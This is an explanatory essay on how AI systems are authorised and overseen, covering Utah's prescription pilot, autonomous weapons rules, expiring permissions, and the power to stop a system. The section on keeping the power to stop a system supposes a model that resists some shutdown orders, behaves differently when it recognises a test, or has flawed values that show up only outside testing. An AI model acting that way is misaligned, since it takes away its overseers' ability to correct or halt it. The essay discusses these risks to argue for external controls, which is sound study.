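Utah can cancel the Doctronic pilot at any time, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the state may do so if the system misses its safety benchmarks. But the agreement doesn't specify how many errors would trigger cancellation. In the final phase, with 5% of renewals checked and an alarm level of 100, detecting a rise in serious errors from 0.5% to 2% would take about 6,600 renewals on average. The state could detect the rise sooner by having physicians check more renewals after every software update and for the drugs where a mistake would do the most harm.

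## Whether to set the standard before deployment or apply it during operation

Utah checks its AI prescription systems before they act alone and keeps checking them afterwards. People disagree about which checks should matter more. Some want designers to set the standard before deployment and then leave individual decisions to the system. Others want a person to be able to veto each decision, or want the system's permission to act alone to expire unless new evidence supports it. Still others want people to be able to stop the system at any time, however well it scores on tests. The disagreement is strongest over weapons, because an error can kill and an operator may have only seconds to prevent it.

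### Fixing the trade-off at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues for setting the standard at the design stage, before deployment, in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He imagines soldiers who know only that a reported threat involves a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so the soldiers look at how a van moves, when it appears and whether it is near known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, designers can build them into a model, which will apply them without stress or fatigue.

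Any rule for acting on the cues has to balance missed threats against strikes on harmless vans. Santoro wants leaders to choose the balance in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because operators under pressure would each choose differently.

He proposes no figures, but the cost rule shows what the choice involves. Let k be the harm of striking a harmless van divided by the harm of missing a threat. Striking has the lower expected cost when the probability that the van is a threat is at least:

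k / (k + 1)

If k is 99, the probability that a van is a threat has to be at least 99%. Suppose one white van in 1,000 is a threat. The odds start at 1 to 999 and have to reach 99 to 1, so even a system that recognised every threat could flag at most one harmless van in about 99,000. Showing this at 95% confidence would require testing about 296,000 harmless vans without a false alarm. If location and timing narrow the search until one van in ten is a threat, the system can flag up to one harmless van in 891. The test then needs only about 2,700 harmless vans, but they would have to fit the same location and timing.

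Critics object that combat is too varied for any test to cover. Santoro replies that if a situation is too novel for a well-trained model, a single operator under extreme pressure is unlikely to do better. This is convincing when the operator has no more information than the system, which is the case he describes. It is weaker if the operator has just heard over the radio that the target is a hospital van. An operator who can't identify the van can also still recognise that the situation is novel and hold fire. Designers could build in the same caution by having the system hand control to an operator when its confidence falls below a threshold, but this works only if the model's confidence scores fall on unfamiliar cases, and they often don't.

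Santoro's *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* applies the argument to a police dispatch system that sends too many officers to minority neighbourhoods. Overriding its recommendations one by one would leave the cause in place and could disrupt service elsewhere, so he would correct the training data and the measures of risk. Those are the right things to correct, but in his example people discover the bias only after a series of incidents, so the designers depend on records of the system in operation.

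Santoro wants people to monitor a deployed system. Operators would look for patterns, such as strikes drifting from what the designers expected, and step in when the whole system seems to be failing. Monitoring can be slow to reveal a problem. If the share of wrong strikes rose from 1% to 5%, the next 50 strikes would include two or three wrong ones on average, with an 8% chance of none. Somebody would also have to find out which strikes were wrong, which is difficult in a war.

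### Keeping a person on each decision

People who want a human veto over each decision argue that a test cannot include situations nobody anticipated. They often cite the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, but neither requires a person to approve every decision.

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify when a person must exercise that judgment. Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, missions or expected enemy countermeasures can require new reviews. Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks don't need these reviews if they target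 only equipment, so the rules are lighter in some of the cases where operators have the least time to step in. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it has to end the attack or request further input from the operator. This form of handover gives the operator a role in some unusual situations without requiring them to approve every shot.

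A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

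Article 14 of the AI Act covers civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their developers must enable an overseer to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system safely, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, is the only use for which the article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover. The listed uses include pricing life and health insurance, but not deciding claims for spoiled food.

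The argument from novelty is weaker when conditions are stable, because a random test also limits how often the agent can be wrong on kinds of claims the test did not contain. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 claims in the test sample are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, divides 30 by 3,000 and predicts that about 1% of future claims will be of new kinds. If the agent got all 3,000 right, its overall error rate is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. It can then be wrong on no more than about a tenth of the claims of new kinds, because otherwise those errors alone would push its overall error rate above 0.1%.

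But a new type of fraud, or an enemy who changes tactics, can make new kinds of case far more common than 1%. An override is most valuable then, if the person recognises the change in time.

### How well people override under time pressure

In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members, after its computer classified the plane as an anti-radar missile. The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) found that the operators had about one minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also criticised the computer's criteria for recognising missiles as much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The case supports Santoro on both counts, since the design was wrong and the last-minute check failed to correct it.

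Experiments also support this. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, staged a fire alarm with artificial smoke and had a robot guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Because only 13 people saw the robot navigate badly, as many as 21% of people in that position might ignore it. The participants were also volunteers with no training in when to distrust the robot.

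Experts have trouble catching wrong suggestions even without an emergency. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. More time alone would therefore not make every reviewer reliable.

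In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles and several forms of AI help. The most useful form depended on whether people were hurried and on how readily they relied on the AI. Changing the interface may therefore improve human override without removing it.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for authorising AI systems, gives a formula that separates the ways an override can fail. Let d be the probability that somebody detects a failure, t the probability that they then act in time, and c the probability that their action contains it. The share of the original harm that remains is:

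1 − d × t × c

Suppose an operator detects 80% of errors, acts in time on half of those, and contains 95% of the errors acted on in time. The override then prevents 38% of the harm. If the operator could act in time on 95% of the detected errors, the override would prevent 72%. This calculation assumes that the errors people catch are as dangerous as the ones they miss.

An override that prevents 38% of the harm may still be worth having. Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 20 are wrong, and a hurried operator stops 38% of the wrong ones (about 7.6) but also blocks 5% of the right ones (49). The override does more good than harm only if a wrong strike is more than about 6.4 times as bad as a missed threat. With enough time, the operator would stop about 14.4 wrong strikes, and the break-even ratio would fall to 3.4 if the operator still blocked 49 right ones. Santoro recommends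 that leaders choose the balance between the two errors, and their choice might justify keeping the override he distrusts. His argument is stronger against making the override the main safeguard than against having one at all.

Witnesses also told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled military decisions under control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Under R-BED, human oversight in general likewise gets no credit until someone has measured it by planting errors at a realistic workload, and it counts as a failed safeguard if the reviewer cannot block or reverse an action.

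### Permission that expires

A third approach is to let a system act alone for a limited time. Under R-BED, which appeared in November 2026, each authorisation has a named authoriser and an expiry date, and an expired authorisation counts as no authorisation. The maximum term is 90 days for systems that could do serious harm and have weak safeguards, outdated evidence or slow detection of harm. The maximum is generally 180 days if the safeguards and evidence are sound, and 365 days if the possible harm is smaller. Srivastava calls these periods illustrative defaults and doesn't derive them from data.

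The organisation sets each tolerated failure rate before testing. A claim that the system stays within that rate remains unresolved unless the upper confidence bound on the system's failure rate is also within it. A system with an unresolved claim about a serious harm cannot get full permission.

Srivastava gives the example of an invented refund agent. Testers force it to attempt refunds above its limit, and the standard requires that no more than 10% of these attempts succeed. None of the first 25 does, but the upper confidence bound on the success rate is 13.7%, so the test doesn't settle whether the agent meets the standard. After the company adds a separate server that checks every refund, none of 60 attempts succeeds, the bound falls to 6.0% and the agent meets the standard. It still gets only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, because nobody has evidence from realistic use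 that it never completes an unauthorised refund. Srivastava notes that 29 trials with no successes are enough for a 10% limit, but the example uses two-sided intervals, which would require 36.

A change to the system can end the permission early. The effect depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence relies on the changed part:

| Role of the changed part in the evidence | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
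|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence no longer counts |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

The table saves an organisation from repeating every test after every update. Its weakness is that many small patches can add up to a large change. Srivastava lets each organisation set its own limit on these patches.

Expiry limits the damage when an agent passes by luck. An agent whose error rate is exactly at the tolerated limit has at most a 5% chance of passing one test at 95% confidence, and at most a 0.25% chance of passing two independent tests in a row. But renewal can take almost as much work as the review it replaces. Suppose the claims agent handles 1,000 claims a month and has to meet a 0.1% standard on fresh claims every 90 days. To pass, it needs 2,995 claims without an error, and it handles only about 3,000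 in that time, so people would have to check nearly all of them.

Good agents would also lose their permission often. An agent with a 0.01% error rate has a 74% chance of passing the 2,995-case test once and a 30% chance of passing it four times in a row. Allowing two errors in about 6,300 cases would raise the chance of four straight passes to roughly 90%, but the agent would need more than six months to handle that many claims. With a 1% standard, people would check 299 claims each time, about one in ten, and the agent would have an 89% chance of passing all four tests. Quarterly renewal on new evidence alone therefore suits busy systems and moderate standards. For strict standards, the organisation has to keep counting older evidence and justify assuming that it still applies.

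In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes recalculating an agent's permissions whenever relevant conditions change, without waiting for a renewal date. A person or organisation first sets a ceiling on what the agent may do. Within that ceiling, the agent's powers depend on evidence that is both valid and applicable to current conditions. Evidence from a calm market, for example, may be valid but not apply during a crash. Software could then lower a trading agent's limits, require human approval or restrict it to recommendations, and restore its powers when evidence supports them again.

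The system also handles decisions that become outdated while they wait. Each change in the agent's powers gets a new version number. Suppose an agent gets permission to place an order under version 41, but its limit tightens before the order leaves the queue. The version is now 42, so the software rejects the order at the last step. Shajari's tests of such rules with a simulated broker show that the software can enforce them, but not that it would reduce harm in other uses.

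Continuous authorisation directly addresses changing conditions, but someone has to anticipate which conditions matter and measure them. If nobody has recorded that the agent's test excluded handwritten receipts, a sharp increase in them will not reduce the agent's powers. Shajari acknowledges that adding a requirement to the software does not guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it. Sequential tests on a random sample of decisions could catch some of these failures, because they respond to errors whatever the cause.

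### Keeping the power to stop the system

Anthropic uses *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) to train its general-access Claude models. The document calls for a kind of human control that remains even when a model tests well. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

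Microsoft drafted a similar rule for its own models. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail a task if it can finish only by working around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, and it intends to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

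The best argument for rules that preserve human override during operation is that some flaws may never show up in a test. If there is a 1% chance that a model has flawed values that affect its behaviour only outside testing, no number of clean tests can rule this out. Being able to stop the model would still limit the damage if the flaw appeared in use.

People who can stop a system still need to know when to stop it. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions an hour and people take two hours to notice a problem, 2,000 more decisions take effect before they can respond. Stopping can also be dangerous, as it would be for a car in the middle of a freeway, which is why Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop that leaves the system in a safe state.

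Training a model to follow a rule also doesn't prove that it will. A model that accepted 299 shutdown orders in a row could still resist as many as 1% of future orders, and more if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Cutting off the model's access to accounts or tools from outside depends less on its cooperation. R-BED likewise requires organisations to use controls outside the model to enforce limits on what an agent may do.

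This position allows a system to handle ordinary cases without review. For example, an insurer could let an AI agent decide individual claims without human approval and still be able to shut it down.

### Who answers for an error

Better data could settle some of these disagreements. Larger tests show whether errors are rare enough, and planting errors shows how many an operator catches. Disagreements about changing conditions are harder to settle, because past data can put a limit on the future error rate only if people also agree on how far conditions might shift. Even if everyone knew that a weapon made fewer errors than any soldier and would continue to, some people would still object to using it without human approval, because they want a particular person to answer for each decision to kill.

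Santoro argues that responsibility extends to everyone who designs, buys, tests or deploys the system. Military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would apply the same distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who followed established procedures in good faith would bear a different responsibility from one who ignored a known fault.

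This works well for negligence but less well for errors that the standard allows. If leaders accept a 1% rate of wrong strikes and the weapon stays within it, each wrong strike is a foreseeable result of a decision everyone made carefully. There may be nobody to blame for one that hits a school. Because R-BED names an authoriser, it would at least be clear who accepted the 1% rate.

Requiring an operator to approve each strike identifies someone to hold responsible, but it can be the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who is blamed for what a machine did, despite having little control over it, a "moral crumple zone". A Patriot operator who has one minute to decide and sees an incoming missile on the screen is close to that position.

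A defense official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command. The official also said the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 maintains that an operator has always been in the loop. That doesn't match the directive's 2023 text, which allows weapons that select and engage targets without further operator input.

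Members of Congress have proposed requiring human judgment by law. U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced *S. 4682* in June 2026 to set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Arms Control Today also reports that the Pentagon took action against Anthropic after the company refused to drop contract limits on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Measuring error rates cannot settle part of that dispute, which was about whether a supplier or the government may set such limits.

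### What rules and bills require

Few of the rules that govern these systems state both an error rate and a confidence level:

| Rule or proposal | Error rate | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | None stated | "Sufficient confidence", with no number |
| EU AI Act | None stated | None stated |
| California's driverless car rules | None implied beyond a test mileage | None stated |
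| Utah's Legion pilot | At most 2%, then 1%, disagreement with physicians | None stated |
| R-BED | The organisation chooses | 95% in its examples |

The directive allows for numerical standards. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous weapons. It also defines minimising failures as reducing them to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, which doesn't require the lowest possible error rate. Article 9 of the AI Act likewise requires developers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but lets them choose the thresholds. Two developers could therefore test similar systems against very different thresholds and both claim to comply.

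Setting a single number in the AI Act would make little sense, since the Act covers systems as different as exam graders and medical devices. Regulators could instead require each developer to publish its chosen error rate, confidence level and number of test cases, much as the IDx-DR researchers did for their eye trial.

The main US AI bills of late 2026 cover the release of advanced models in general. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions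 against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Transformer reports no error rate or confidence level in any of them.

The difference between a law that requires approval and one that only lets the government block a model matters most when test results are inconclusive. For example, producing no harmful output on AdvBench's 520 prompts doesn't show whether a model meets a 0.1% limit on such output. The developer can still release the model if the government has to prove that it exceeds the limit, but not if the developer has to prove that it meets the limit.
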